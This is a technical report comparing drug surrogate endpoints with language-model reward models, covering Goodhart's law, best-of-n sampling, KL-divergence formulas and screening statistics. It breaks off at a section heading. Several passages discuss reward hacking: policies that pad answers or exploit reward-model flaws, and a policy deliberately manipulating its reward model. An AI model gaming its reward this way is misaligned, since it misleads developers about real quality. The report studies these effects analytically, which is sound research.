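# How far a proxy can be pushed before the true outcome stops following: drug trials and reward models compared

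## Proxies, true outcomes and three ways they part

A proxy is a quantity that people measure and optimize in place of the outcome they want, called the true outcome, usually because the true outcome is slow to arrive or expensive to observe. Doctors who treat high blood pressure want to prevent strokes, but a stroke may be ten years away, so they use blood pressure as the proxy because they can measure it today. Developers of a language model want answers that people endorse, but human readers are slow and cost money, so the developers train a second model to predict what readers would prefer and use its score as the proxy.

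A proxy that tracks the true outcome under light use can stop tracking it when people optimize for the proxy harder. Optimization pressure is how hard they optimize. In medicine, more pressure can mean a larger dose, or a longer list of candidate drugs from which a company picks the one that scores best on the proxy. In machine learning, it can mean more training or more sampled answers to choose from. Both fields have measured how the true outcome changes as pressure rises, but their methods differ so much that the results are hard to compare without shared definitions.

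### A drug judged by a surrogate endpoint

To find out whether a drug works, researchers run a randomized trial. They assign patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo, then follow both groups and compare what happens to them. Because only chance decided who got which treatment, the drug caused any difference too large to be luck.

In a drug trial, researchers compare groups on a measurement called the endpoint. Ideally, this is a clinical outcome, meaning how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a substitute for a clinical outcome. Under the standard US definition, in the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a surrogate does not measure the clinical benefit itself, but researchers expect it to predict that benefit on the basis of epidemiologic, therapeutic or other scientific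 evidence. Regulators' use of a surrogate depends on the strength of this evidence. A "validated" surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical data behind it, and can support a drug's approval on its own. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but too little clinical data; regulators may grant accelerated approval based on it, and have required companies to run confirmatory trials afterwards. "Candidate" surrogates have less support than either and are still being evaluated.

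Blood pressure is the classic example of a successful surrogate. Lowering it does nothing that a patient would notice, but trials had amply shown that it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so the maker of a new blood-pressure drug needed to show only the drop in pressure (Ellenberg, 1993, *Surrogate endpoints*). Surrogates are attractive mainly because they give results sooner, but they also avoid a problem with long trials. Many patients in those trials die of something else or go on to other treatments, and both make survival harder to compare. Other surrogates have less evidence behind them. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* (Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani, 2017) cites an analysis of 626 randomized trials in which 17% had a surrogate as their primary outcome, and only a third of those discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

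### A language model judged by a reward model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible responses to a prompt. When researchers optimize such a model, they call it the policy and its starting version the reference policy.

A reward model scores the policy's responses. Developers show annotators many thousands of pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, and record which response they prefer. They then train a model to output a single number for any prompt and response, so that preferred responses tend to get higher numbers. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also adopts for noisy labels. In its simplest form, an annotator prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)})$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the two rewards. This probability is 50%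 when the rewards are equal and about 88% when $r_a$ is higher by 2. The trained model's output is the proxy reward.

Developers commonly push on a reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses from the policy, score them all and keep the top scorer. This requires no retraining, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to summaries, describes the result as a "mildly optimized policy". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy (KL divergence measures how far it has moved). One reason for caution, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement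 Learning* (2026) stresses, is that the policy learns from its own current output. As the policy changes, the reward model scores text that is less and less like its training data.

For reward models, the equivalent of counting strokes would be asking people to judge every optimized answer at every level of pressure, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated one large reward model's scores as the true outcome. They used it to label comparisons and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They could then look up the true score (the gold reward) at any level of pressure, which no drug trial can do. As they acknowledge, the experiment doesn't measure any gap between the gold reward and what people actually want.

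### Shortfall, plateau, reversal

Let $x$ be the optimization pressure, with $x=0$ meaning none. Let $P(x)$ and $T(x)$ be the improvements in the proxy and the true outcome since $x=0$. The promised gain, $Q(x)$, is the improvement in the true outcome that we would predict from $P(x)$, using the relation between proxy and true outcome observed before optimization. The **shortfall** at pressure $x$ is $Q(x)-T(x)$.

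In the mildest pattern, the true gain $T$ rises with every increase in pressure but falls short of the promised gain $Q$. On a graph with pressure on the horizontal axis, both are lines rising from the origin, with $T$ less steep than $Q$. A drug that lowers blood pressure as planned but prevents only half the expected strokes could fit this pattern. The shortfall can also be negative, meaning that the true gain exceeds the promised one. Ellenberg describes a trial of interferon gamma in chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, where the drug protected patients well against serious infections even though the laboratory markers through which it was expected to work did not change.

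A **plateau** is a curve that climbs, bends and runs flat: beyond some pressure $T$ stays constant while $P$ keeps rising. Aouad and colleagues derive a ceiling of this shape for an idealized version of preference learning. The most true reward that any policy can gain grows with pressure until the pressure outruns the information in the comparison data, and after that more pressure buys nothing. (This is a limit on the best possible policy. A real one can do worse, and fall.)

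In a **reversal**, the true outcome $T$ rises until the pressure reaches a **turning point**, $x^*$, and then falls, even though the proxy $P$ is still improving. Just past the turning point, $T$ may still be better than it was at the start. The pressure at which the whole gain is lost is different from $x^*$ and often much higher. If $T$ worsens from the first increment of pressure, the turning point is zero.

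Machine-learning researchers often use "overoptimization" or "reward hacking" for what this report calls a reversal. For instance, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adopts an existing definition of reward hacking in which optimizing the proxy strictly lowers the expected true reward, so a shortfall of any size does not qualify.

### Why two measurements are not enough

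A trial that compares one dose with a placebo measures the true outcome at only two levels of pressure on the proxy, and so does a comparison of a language model before and after training. If the true gain is positive but disappointing, it is consistent with all three curves.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes an example in which a model can give only three responses to a certain prompt. A good response has probability 0.49, true acceptability 0.9 and reward 0.62. A mediocre one has the same probability, acceptability 0.6 and reward 0.48. The worst has probability 0.02 and acceptability 0.4, but it has the highest reward, 0.64, because the reward model gives weight to a spurious feature that this response has in abundance.

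On the model's ordinary output this reward looks excellent. Its correlation with acceptability, worked out from the numbers above, is about 0.88. Now apply best-of-n sampling. The rare response wins whenever it turns up among the n draws, which happens with probability $1-0.98^n$. The mediocre one wins only if all n draws are mediocre, with probability $0.49^n$. The good one wins otherwise. That gives these averages:

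| Responses drawn (n) | Average proxy reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.587 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 18 | 0.626 | 0.748 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

The proxy keeps improving as n increases, but the true outcome peaks at n = 4 and returns to roughly its starting value by n = 18. An experimenter who measured only n = 1 and n = 18 would miss a ten-point gain and its loss, and would conclude that selection has almost no effect. Measuring only n = 1 and n = 4 would make the same method look clearly successful, while measuring only n = 1 and n = 100 would make it look disastrous.

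Detecting a turning point takes measurements at three or more levels of pressure, enough to show a rise and then a fall. Three may still be too few. For example, measurements at 1, 2 and 4 show only improvement if none of them lies beyond the peak. The differences between measurements must also be larger than the noise. Plateaus are especially hard to establish because one has to rule out a slow rise or fall.

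Two-armed drug trials have this problem. Ellenberg reports a large placebo-controlled trial of zidovudine in people with HIV but no symptoms yet. The drug affected their count of CD4 cells, the immune cells whose decline marks the disease, but it changed neither clinical progression nor mortality. The drug could have no benefit for such patients at any dose, or the trial's dose could have been so far past the turning point that it lost the benefit a smaller dose would have given. Even if the second explanation seems unlikely, the two arms alone cannot rule it out.

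Her older example comes from US Veterans Administration trials between 1960 and 1975, which compared a high dose of diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, with a low dose and with placebo in men with prostate cancer. The high dose shrank tumours more and delayed progression, yet the men on the low dose or on placebo lived longer, almost surely because the drug is toxic to the heart. Trials of only the high dose and placebo would have shown that the drug was harmful, but not that a low dose avoided the damage. However, Ellenberg's summary does not compare survival on the low dose with survival on placebo, so it shows that survival fell between the low and high doses but not that it rose between placebo and the low dose.

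In machine learning, extra levels are easy to test, and the danger is stopping too soon. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a best-of-n experiment in which the true score of answers picked by a learned checker rose until about n = 512, then collapsed to 0.10 by n = 2,048. Answers picked by a sound checker, which tests by execution, kept improving and reached 0.83. If the experiment had stopped at n = 512, it would have shown no sign of the learned checker's failure.

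### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The general observation is known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Both versions describe the failure as something that either happens or doesn't. Neither specifies how hard the measure must be pushed before it fails, or whether the true outcome then improves more slowly, stops improving or gets worse.

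*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which a proxy can diverge from the true outcome. The distinction is useful because the mechanisms do not all change the relationship between the two in the same way.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy also selects for random error. If the proxy equals the true value plus a random error, the highest scorer probably has both a high true value and a lucky error, so its true value tends to be lower than its score. In medicine, simulations cited by Heneghan and colleagues show that a trial stopped early on the basis of a few events tends to overstate the drug's effect. In machine learning, the top scorer among a thousand sampled answers owes part of its lead to the reward model's random errors. Gao and colleagues show that if the true values and the errors are independent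 and normally distributed, the expected true value rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy, so it falls short of the proxy but never starts to decline. This result depends on the normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that when extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme true values, proxy and true value become negatively correlated among the top scores.

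Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization moves into a region where the old relation no longer holds. Lowering high blood pressure prevents strokes, but the benefit does not continue down to the pressure at which the patient faints. Gao and colleagues give answer length as a reward-model example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length even when answers become too long for readers. They think extremal Goodhart is the main cause of the falls in gold reward in their experiments. The change in the relation is also hard to predict. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents, compares the problem to extrapolation, since data from the ordinary range may contain no sign of the change.

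In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the true outcome are correlated, but the intervention changes the proxy in a way that doesn't improve the true outcome. *Causality, mediation and time* describes the ideal surrogate as one through which the drug's entire effect passes, but drugs regularly have other effects. Rosiglitazone lowered blood glucose in people with diabetes, but the European Union withdrew it because it increased cardiovascular events. A more famous case is the antiarrhythmic drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but raised mortality. For language models, suppose that informative answers are both longer and better. A policy that learns to pad its answers then gains reward without making them more informative. Padding only wastes the reader's time, and Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. In medicine, a drug's other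 effects can kill, so the same mechanism can make the true outcome worse as the proxy improves.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. A trial team that wants a positive result can publish a different primary outcome from the one it registered. Heneghan and colleagues cite a review in which the median share of trials with such a discrepancy was 31%, although that figure does not show why the outcomes differed. The machine-learning equivalent would be a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this, and warned that their fitted curves might no longer hold once models could.

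## Dose, number of candidates and KL divergence as measures of pressure

A turning point is a position on the horizontal axis, so its value depends on whether that axis measures milligrams, a target level of a blood marker, the number of compounds or answers to choose from, training steps or KL divergence. Most of these measures allow fair comparisons only within a single drug or training method.

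### Doses and treatment targets

A dose is an amount of drug, usually measured in milligrams. Equal doses of the same drug don't put equal pressure on every patient. Someone with failing kidneys may clear the drug slowly and have much more of it in the blood. The FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), a guideline for drug companies, describes two finer scales: milligrams per kilogram of body weight and concentration in the blood. These come closer to the patient's real exposure, but they can mislead if another trait, such as the severity of the illness, affects both exposure and response.

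Milligrams of two different drugs are not comparable, so pharmacologists compare drugs by potency, the amount needed for a given effect, and by efficacy, the largest effect that any amount can produce. Efficacy matters here because dose-response curves often flatten into a plateau. According to the FDA, companies have often first sold drugs at doses well into this plateau. High doses of thiazide diuretics, for example, lowered patients' potassium without controlling their blood pressure any better. On the plateau, a larger dose still causes more side effects but doesn't push the proxy any further.

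Doctors can also aim for a level of the proxy and adjust the dose until the patient reaches it. In anaemia, the target may be a haemoglobin level in grams per decilitre. Targets are comparable across drugs that act on the same marker, because a gram per decilitre means the same whichever drug produces it. They are less comparable across patients, since one may need a small dose and another a very large one. If patients are then grouped by the dose they ended up on, poor responders are concentrated in the high-dose group, and the drug seems to lose its effect at high doses even if it doesn't. The FDA calls the resulting inverted-U dose-response curve misleading and recommends randomizing patients to several fixed doses.

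In machine learning, the equivalent of a treatment target is to put the proxy reward itself on the horizontal axis. Gao and colleagues tried this and found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike than when plotted against KL divergence. But reward-model scores have no natural zero or unit, so before comparing reward models, the researchers had to shift each one's scores to make the starting policy average zero, then rescale them.

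### Candidates and training steps

The number of candidates, n, avoids the problem of units. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* notes that rescaling the scores doesn't affect best-of-n as long as their order is preserved, because the same candidate is still chosen. The number n also means the same thing in different pools. If we draw n candidates and then one more, and there are no ties, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to score highest, so the best of the original n outscores the extra one with probability n/(n + 1). That is 80% for n = 4 and 99.9% for n = 1,000, whether the candidates are molecules or summaries.

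This guarantees only the winner's rank. How much better the winner is depends on how varied the pool was, and the best of a thousand nearly identical compounds will be barely better than the rest. The argument also assumes independent draws, so a chemical library full of similar compounds may count as far fewer draws than its size suggests.

Training steps are the hardest measure to compare across experiments, because the effect of each update to the policy depends on settings such as the learning rate and the batch size. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty. With a strong penalty it levelled off, so further steps moved the policy no further from its starting point. A policy with 6 billion parameters also moved less than one with 1.2 billion after the same number of steps.

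### KL divergence

KL divergence measures the change in the policy's behaviour instead of the effort that went into changing it. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

KL divergence is calculated by dividing the probability of a response $y$ under the optimized policy by its probability under the reference policy, taking the logarithm, and averaging over many responses written by the optimized policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures*, an online lecture, traces the idea to Kullback and Leibler, who in 1951 used this log ratio as the amount of information a single draw gives for telling two distributions apart.

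OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a more concrete way to interpret KL divergence. If a policy samples from the reference policy but discards every response outside some subset, its KL divergence from the reference policy is minus the natural logarithm of that subset's probability under the reference policy. Keeping only the best tenth of responses gives a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, and 10 nats corresponds to keeping about one response in 22,000.

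KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. With continuous scores, the divergence of the best-of-1,000 policy from the reference policy is 5.9 nats. The divergence in the other direction is 992 nats, because the reference policy often produces poor responses that the best-of-1,000 policy almost never produces. Researchers who study overoptimization use the first direction.

One nat does have some common meaning across methods, because KL divergence limits how far the average proxy reward can rise. Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the average gain in a reward is at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ if the reference policy's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Under that condition, 10 nats can raise the average proxy reward by at most about 4.5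 standard deviations, whatever the method. The square root is also why Gao and colleagues plot their results against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

This is only an upper limit, and KL can increase without changing either reward. Suppose the reference policy begins half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and neither reward depends on the choice. A policy that always says "Certainly" is 0.69 nats from the reference, further than best-of-4, but scores no higher on either reward. Conversely, Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. They found clean trends within each method but advise against using KL to compare methods, since reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain.

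A low KL divergence does not guarantee safety either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively common, some policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward despite a KL penalty while being no more useful than the model they started from.

### Deriving the best-of-n formula

For best-of-n, we can calculate the KL divergence without running a model. Assume that scores are continuous, so that ties never happen.

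We can replace each response's score with its rank $u$, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score lower. A response with a rank of 0.9 scores higher than 90% of them. The ranks of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 throughout that range.

Now suppose we draw n responses and keep the best. The best response ranks below $u$ only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of its rank, $n u^{n-1}$. Since the original density was 1, this is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of a response at rank $u$. With n = 4, the very best responses become four times as likely, while a median response becomes half as likely.

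The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du.$$

Integration by parts shows that the last integral equals $-1/n$: the boundary term $u^n\log u$ vanishes at both ends, which leaves $-\int_0^1 u^{n-1}du$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The first term, log n, is the KL divergence of a policy that always samples from the top 1/n of responses. Best-of-n has a KL divergence up to one nat lower because the winner often falls outside that group.

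| Responses drawn (n) | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

In best-of-n sampling, doubling n once it is large adds only about 0.69 nats of KL divergence. Going from 5.9 nats to 10 takes sixty times as many samples, which is why OpenAI considers the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

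Suppose we keep sampling until a response clears a fixed score, and one response in 16 does. This takes 16 draws on average, the same as best-of-16, but the KL divergence is higher, at log 16 (2.77 nats), because we reject every response below the threshold. This is the closest sampling method to a treatment target, since it fixes the proxy score to be reached and lets the number of draws vary.

### When the formula is only an upper bound

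Papers including *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and Gao and colleagues' study used the formula as if it were exact, but language models produce discrete text and can give the same answer twice. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence when the set of responses is finite. Mroueh extended the bound to more general settings and showed that equality holds if there are infinitely many possible responses, each has its own reward, and the rewards are continuously distributed.

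The simplest counterexample has two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. After a few draws, best-of-n almost always returns the good one, so further draws barely change the output. The true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases.

The formula's error depends mainly on whether samples repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $\delta$ at one in a million, this bound is less than 0.0005 nats for n = 16, but about 2 nats for n = 1,000, which is too loose to be of much use. Long answers usually have tiny probabilities, so the formula should work well for them. It is less reliable for short factual answers, and the researchers found it loose even at n ≈ 20 for the prompt "What is the capital of France?" They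 propose an estimator that also uses the winning response's probability, and it follows the true value closely in their numerical tests.

Ties and repeats can move a turning point. In the three-response example from the previous section, the formula gives 0.64 nats for the turning point (n = 4) and 1.95 nats for the point where the whole gain is lost (n = 18). Calculating them directly from the probabilities gives 0.47 and 1.07 nats. An experimenter who relied on the formula would conclude that the policy could move almost twice as far as it can before losing its whole gain.

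### Is a higher dose the same kind of optimization as selection?

Raising a dose and lengthening a list of candidates are similar in three ways, though each similarity is looser than it first appears. Both push a proxy up, both can take it outside the range in which anyone checked it, and both can have side effects. If these similarities are enough to make them the same kind of optimization, evidence about one should carry over to the other.

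Selecting the highest-scoring candidate never lowers the average proxy score. Mroueh shows that the selected response's reward is at least as high as an ordinary response's at every quantile. A drug's effect, however, may level off as the dose rises, and the FDA notes that drugs that partly activate and partly block the same target can work less well at higher doses.

Raising the dose and raising n also go beyond the checked range in different ways. A high dose can put a body in a state that researchers have never observed. Best-of-n selects only from responses the model could already produce, and it makes none of them more than n times as likely, because the factor $nu^{n-1}$ never exceeds n. But it favors high-scoring responses, few of which have been checked. The winner of 1,000 draws is in the top 0.1% of responses 63% of the time, while a random validation sample of 500 has only a 39%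 chance of containing any response from that top 0.1%.

The FDA describes every drug dose as a mixture of desirable and undesirable effects. Selecting answers with a reward model also has side effects, because the selected answers have more of whatever the model overrates, such as length.

The main objection is that a dose scales the effects of one fixed drug, while selection chooses among different drugs. This has practical consequences. Researchers who have studied a drug at a low dose have some idea of what to watch for at a higher one, though a mild effect may become a deadly one. A new molecule may have a side effect that no other candidate had. Selection is also subject to regressional Goodhart, because it favours lucky scores. Raising a dose that the researchers fixed in advance selects nothing, so this bias doesn't arise. (It comes back if they test several doses and keep the one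 with the best result.)

Abram Demski makes a similar distinction in *Selection vs Control*, where he argues that the word "optimization" covers two clusters of processes that we should separate. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay, illustrates control with a heat-seeking missile, which steers towards its target along a single path, and selection with a device that could teleport you anywhere and back, so that you could try places and reject them. A screening programme is selecting, because it can reject a compound and try another, whereas a doctor who raises a patient's dose is controlling, and some of the possible effects are irreversible.

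A good reply to the objection is that selection looks like a dose if the thing being treated is the whole distribution of answers. The policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add to one. Weakening the penalty scales up one fixed pattern of changes, much as raising a dose does. Best-of-n comes close to the same result. In a three-response example, Beirami and colleagues found that it traded KL divergence for win rate almost as well as this ideal policy.

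The reply works for distributions but not for individual answers. A user receives one answer, just as a patient takes one drug, and more selection replaces that answer with a different one instead of giving more of the same. The comparison between a single answer and a single drug is the one that matters for predicting harms, so the objection still holds.

Screening drug candidates resembles best-of-n sampling, and the statistics of picking the top scorer apply to both. But a company tests its chosen molecule in people before selling it, then gives every patient the same molecule. Best-of-n sampling picks a new response for each prompt, which usually reaches the user without another check.

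The coefficient used in activation steering resembles a dose more closely than the number of candidates or KL divergence does. Developers multiply a fixed vector by this coefficient and add the result to a language model's internal activations. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the coefficient from 1 to 20 while steering models towards various personas. As the coefficient rose, the intended trait grew stronger, peaked at low to moderate values and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) likewise describes weak steering as ineffective and overly strong steering as damaging.

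Steering coefficients, like milligrams of different drugs, are not directly comparable. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 of a model as at layer 22, and the output became incoherent. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) borrows potency and efficacy from pharmacology to compare steering across settings. It estimates how far one response curve is shifted sideways from the other, rather than using the ratio of their slopes, which changes with the dose and breaks down near a ceiling. But steering is not usually used to optimize against a reward model, so these experiments provide little evidence about where gold reward starts to fall.

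Reinforcement learning against a reward model is partly like raising a dose and partly like screening candidates. The policy moves gradually away from its starting point, as a treatment does when the dose rises, but its direction can change as new scores come in. The nearest equivalent in drug development is a chemist who alters a molecule, tests it and alters it again. A trial that raises the dose of an unchanged drug has no such feedback, so it can show what too much of one treatment does but not what a search might find.

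## What statistics predicts when the best-scoring candidate is picked

Picking the top scorer can lead to a shortfall, a plateau or a reversal, depending on how the proxy and the true outcome vary together across candidates. The simplest assumption is that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are positively correlated, in which case a larger pool of candidates always gives a better true outcome on average.

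### The normal model

Let $P$ be a candidate's proxy score and $T$ its true value, each measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between them, which is the proxy's predictive validity. We can then write

$$T=\rho P+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E,$$

where $E$ is a standard normal variable independent of $P$ and covers everything about the candidate that the proxy misses. Because selection depends only on $P$, the winner's $E$ is still zero on average. The winner's expected true value is therefore $\rho m_n$, where $m_n$ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

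These maxima are about 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100, 3.24 for n = 1,000 and 3.85 for n = 10,000. With $\rho=0.5$, the winner's expected true value is half as large, at 0.77, 1.25, 1.62 and 1.93. It keeps rising with n, but each tenfold increase in the pool adds less than the one before (0.48, 0.37 and 0.31).

If a company takes the scores at face value, it expects, for example, a molecule that is 3.85 standard deviations above average on the proxy to be equally far above average in patients. The average shortfall from such expectations grows from 0.77 standard deviations at n = 10 to 1.93 at n = 10,000. A company that had measured $\rho$ beforehand would halve its expectations and be right on average. In this model, the shortfall comes from misreading the score, so the company can correct it without changing how it selects molecules. Retchin, Wang and colleagues (2024) made such a correction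 in *DrugGym*, a simulator of drug-discovery campaigns. High predicted scores in their simulations were overestimates on average, so they estimated the bias from molecules with both a prediction and a measurement, and removed it.

Gao and colleagues use an equivalent model for regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy reward $\hat X$ is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normal, the expected gold reward at a given proxy reward $\hat x$ is

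$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\left(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction at the end, which equals $\rho^2$, is the share of any extra proxy reward that is real. At $\rho=0.5$, the noise has three times the variance of the gold reward, so only a quarter of the extra proxy reward is real. The winner is the same as before, but the units are different. The first calculation put each reward on its own scale, whereas here they share one, on which the proxy's standard deviation is twice the gold reward's.

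The formula also holds approximately for non-normal noise that stays within a narrow enough range. In both cases the gold reward has to rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward eventually fell as proxy reward rose, so they concluded that either the noise broke these assumptions or something other than regressional Goodhart was involved.

### Better screens against bigger screens

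A company can choose better drug candidates by testing more of them or by using a test that correlates better with the true outcome. Scannell and Bosley compared the two approaches in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They wanted to explain why the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratories became far more productive. For instance, the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s.

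Scannell and Bosley's model uses the same normal distribution, but the company advances every candidate that clears a threshold on the proxy. If one candidate in 1,000 clears it, the company must screen 1,000 for each one it advances, so a stricter threshold requires higher throughput. They judged each screen by the share of advanced candidates that were successes, meaning they also cleared a bar on the true outcome. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved this share more than a tenfold increase in throughput did. When successes were rare, a change of 0.1 could offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in throughput. At very low correlations, extra throughput barely helped.

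The simple model gives similar exchange rates. With $\rho=0.6$ and 1,000 candidates, the winner's expected true value is 1.94. With $\rho=0.5$, it takes about 12,000 candidates to match that. The rate depends on the starting point, because what counts is the proportional rise in $\rho$:

| Change in $\rho$ | Candidates at the higher $\rho$ | Candidates needed at the lower $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1,000 | about 75,000 |
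| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1,000 | about 12,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10,000 | about 300,000 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1,000 | about 4,400 |

The result changes little if we replace average true value with the chance that the selected candidate is truly in the top 1%, which is closer to Scannell and Bosley's measure. At $\rho=0.5$, the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates has about a 21% chance of truly being in the top 1%. Raising $\rho$ to 0.6 increases that chance to about 32%, and so does making the pool ten times larger.

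Scannell and Bosley also modelled several screens in a row. In one comparison, each screen advanced the top tenth of candidates, and a success was a candidate in the true top tenth. A single screen with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates per success. Three screens with correlations of 0.6 needed 70, and a smaller share of the candidates they passed were successes. Adding a screen can lower that share if the new screen mostly repeats an earlier one and correlates poorly with the outcome.

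Scannell and Bosley argue that productivity declined because drug companies ran out of diseases for which they had highly predictive tests and moved on to diseases with worse ones. The model makes this plausible, since a small fall in validity could cancel out a large gain in speed. It doesn't establish that validity fell, and Scannell and Bosley note that companies never directly measure most of these correlations.

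Retchin and colleagues tested the same trade-off in a less abstract simulation, in which chemists modify molecules step by step until one meets targets for potency and two other properties. They added normal errors to the predicted potency, measured in pIC50 units, where one unit is a tenfold difference in the concentration needed. With a budget of 100 molecules, campaigns succeeded 51% of the time when the error's standard deviation was 0.5 units and 1% of the time when it was 2. The noisier campaigns needed a budget of about 1,600 molecules to nearly match the others. The simulation treats computed docking scores as the true potency, much as Gao and colleagues treat one reward model's scores as the truth. Its errors are also normal and unbiased by construction, so it can show that noise wastes a budget but could not have revealed a reversal caused by another kind of error.

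### One artifact in ten thousand

Best-of-n produces a reversal only if higher-scoring candidates are worse on average over some range of scores, and the pool is large enough for winners to come from that range. Let $g(p)$ be the average true value of candidates with score $p$. The winner's expected true value is the average of $g$ over the winning scores, which move up as n grows. If $g$ never decreases, the winner's expected true value can't decrease either.

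That range can contain very few candidates. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an artifact, meaning its score comes from a flaw in the test. Artifacts always outscore all other candidates but have a true value of 0, the same as an average candidate. The others follow the normal model with $\rho=0.5$. A pool of n candidates contains no artifact with probability $0.9999^n$, and otherwise an artifact is picked. The picked candidate's expected true value is therefore $0.9999^n\times0.5\,m_n$.

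| Candidates (n) | Chance that an artifact wins | True value without artifacts | True value with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.93 | 0.71 |

The turning point is near n = 900. By n = 10,000, the winner is on average worse than the winner from ten candidates, even though its score is far higher. If artifacts were a hundred times rarer, at one in a million, the reversal would still happen, but the turning point would move to roughly n = 50,000.

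Predictive validity hardly registers the problem. If the artifacts score six standard deviations above average, they lower the correlation between proxy and true value from 0.5 to 0.499. A validation study of 500 random candidates has a 95% chance of including no artifact at all. Two tests with the same measured validity can therefore have very different turning points, and Scannell and Bosley's comparison of validity with throughput holds only while the pool is too small to contain many artifacts. (In drug screening, some compounds get their excellent docking scores from errors in the scoring program.)

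### Heavy-tailed errors

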